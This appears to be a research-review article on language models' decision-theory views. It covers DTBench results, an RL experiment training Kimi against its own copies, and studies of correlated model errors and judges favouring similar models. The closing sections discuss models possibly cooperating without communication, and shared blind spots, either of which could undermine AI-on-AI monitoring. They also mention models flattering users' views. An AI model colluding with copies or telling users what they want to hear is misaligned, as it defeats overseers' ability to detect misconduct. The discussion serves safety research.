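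One of those 12 concerned a letter from a blackmailer who is also a perfect predictor. The blackmailer demands $100 million, and a scandal would cost you $150 million. The letter arrives only if there is no scandal and you will pay, or if there is a scandal and you won't. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and someone who always refuses loses less overall. Mythos 5 refused, but in its reasoning it had recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory and recalled which answer the paper defends. It's hard to tell from a case like this whether the model reasons by the theory or remembers the paper's answer.

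Cooper, who checked the DTBench answers, also reviewed the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. Sixteen were poor measures of what the model would choose, because they tested things like agreement with a particular argument. On 13 of the other 17, Cooper thought functional decision theory gave the same answer as evidential decision theory. Opus departed from both theories in those cases, so calling it a follower of either would be too simple.

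### Training Kimi against its own copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning (RL), or training by rewards, could change the view of decision theory held by Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. For comparison, the researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision theory, and each model chose functional decision theory in all 100 of its samples.

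The training worked as follows.

1. Kimi reads a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a copy of Kimi reading the same text. In one version, two market vendors decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 points and the other loses 1.
2. Kimi answers the same prompt 16 times, reasoning before each choice.
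3. Each answer's score is the average number of points it would earn against the other 15 answers.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15 ≈ 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, and scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0)/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so the algorithm reinforces defecting by 0.85 and discourages cooperating by 0.28. With these payoffs, defectors outscore cooperators by 1.13 points in every group that contains both choices.

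If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, and if all 16 defect, each scores 0. In both cases every score equals the average, so the algorithm changes nothing. It therefore never rewards Kimi for the advantage a group of cooperators has over a group of defectors, which is the whole reason to cooperate with a copy.

Training moves the model toward defection because the algorithm judges each answer by what it earns while the other answers stay fixed, much as causal decision theory judges a choice. Subtracting the average isn't the underlying cause. According to a reply to a commenter's question, that step mainly reduces noise. Training on raw scores would also move the model toward defection on average, since defectors have higher raw scores than cooperators in the same group. By the end of training, Kimi was earning fewer points against its copies than it had at the start.

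The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On the DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or groups of agents, and 3 were abstract, so the change had spread well beyond the kind of game used in training.

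The effect of training depended on how the question was asked. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterward it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, Kimi said no in all 20 samples both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have led Kimi back to the forum's arguments for cooperating.

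The researchers describe this as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They used a very simple setup, designed to produce the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies train their products on games so similar to this one. More realistic training with several agents may push models only weakly toward causal decision theory, although there may be far more of it. Other training could also override the effect, and the researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect is in commercial models.

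The direction of the effect depends on how developers assign rewards. If all the copies working on a task share one reward, mutual cooperation earns more than a mixture of cooperation and defection, so training favors mutual cooperation. Companies have a commercial reason to assign shared rewards, since they want their agents to work well together. They have less reason to train a model to cooperate with outsiders merely because its choices might be correlated with those of the outsiders.

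### Whether defecting means rejecting functional decision theory

One commenter who generally prefers functional decision theory objected that the theory probably recommends defecting in this setup. If so, learning to defect is not in itself a move away from it. The commenter still thought the shift toward causal decision theory made sense, because causal decision theory has a more straightforward argument for defecting and people associate it with defection.

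One reason to take the objection seriously is that Kimi's rewards differed from the points in the story. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, so the adjusted scores in each group add up to zero. A group in which everyone cooperates therefore gets no more reinforcement than one in which everyone defects. An agent that knew this and cared only about reinforcement would gain nothing from joint cooperation.

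The other reason is that two copies of a language model don't always make the same choice, because models pick their words partly at random. What the copies share is the probability of cooperating, p. In general,

C = (variance of p) / (m × (1 − m)),

where m is Kimi's average estimate of p. As with separate training runs of one network, C is zero if Kimi knows p, and 1/3 if every value seems equally likely (a variance of 1/12 and an m of 1/2). Cooperating in this game costs 1 point and gives the copy 2, so C must be greater than 0.5, just as in Christiano's game. Even an evidential reasoner should defect in either case. Cooperating is the better choice only if Kimi thinks p is probably close to 0 or close to 1 but doesn't know which.

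A model that has seen statistics on how often it cooperates has less evidential reason to cooperate with its copies than one that hasn't. This weakens the argument that AIs will cooperate automatically because they run the same program.

### Similar answers on other questions

Outside decision theory, there is much more evidence that models resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one set of test questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

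In the same paper, 20 models rated how well applicants' resumes suited various jobs. Models from different companies tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this correlation. If a person rates an applicant too low, every model that rates them correctly will appear to have rated them too high.

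The consequences can still be large. Suppose 20 companies each interview the top quarter of applicants. If they ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the researchers had each company use a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* corrects for the fact that accurate models agree partly because they are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The paper therefore measures similarity as

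(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

More capable models still make more similar mistakes after this correction. The paper also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

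Shared mistakes are enough to explain much of the agreement between similar models, without any loyalty between them. If a model acting as a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer correct. But if people relied on one AI to catch another's misconduct, a shared blind spot could let that misconduct through even if the two were not cooperating.

Open-ended tasks allow a more direct comparison with people. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, also found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests.

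These results show that models form a narrower group than people do, but not that they would agree about betrayal.

### How far the asymmetry holds

Answers to Newcomb's problem allow a rough comparison of how often models agree with each other and with people. If every model one-boxes, as in the informal test, any two models agree. If a share h of a group of people one-box, a model agrees with a random member of the group with probability h, and two random members agree with each other with probability h² + (1 − h)².

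| Group | Share who one-box | Two people agree | A model and a person agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who chose one of the two answers (21% against 31%) | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| An evenly divided public | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LessWrong users in 2013 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Models agree with each other more than with any of these groups, as the claimed asymmetry requires. But a model agrees with a random member of the public as often as two members of the public agree with each other, and it agrees with LessWrong users more often than those users agree with each other. The models have mostly adopted the view of one small group of people who write a lot about the subject, as we might expect if the models learned it from text.

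It is less clear that models would act on this view. One commenter on the Kimi experiment doubted that a model has a single preference, since it can play characters who favor any decision theory. The commenter suspected that models say what they expect the user wants to hear, and that people who bring up functional decision theory usually like it. If so, a model could give the same answer 100 times out of 100, and we still wouldn't know what it would do with something at stake.

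Another commenter pointed out that standard reinforcement learning in theory rewards causal reasoning, yet the models that companies release increasingly reject causal decision theory. Either their training doesn't reward causal behavior much in practice, or the models behave differently from how they describe themselves. Someone who had worked on DTBench favored the first explanation and thought companies were not yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. The commenter wanted a benchmark of what models do, to go with the one that records what they endorse.

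In the Kimi experiment, training the model to defect made it more likely to endorse causal decision theory. This links behavior to stated views, but it doesn't show that a model that endorses functional decision theory will cooperate. In Affonso's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, models' cooperation rates varied far more than we would expect given that they nearly all agree about Newcomb's problem. But those games were not specifically about playing against copies, so the theories didn't necessarily call for cooperation.

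If models do act on functional decision theory, it matters whose decisions they treat as the same as their own. Anthropic notes that models inclined to evidential reasoning might cooperate with each other without communicating, which would make it harder to use them to monitor one another. It adds that other agents might also find these models easier to cooperate with. People would benefit only if a model treated their choices as linked to its own. None of these experiments had the same model play the same game against a copy of itself, another company's model and a person.
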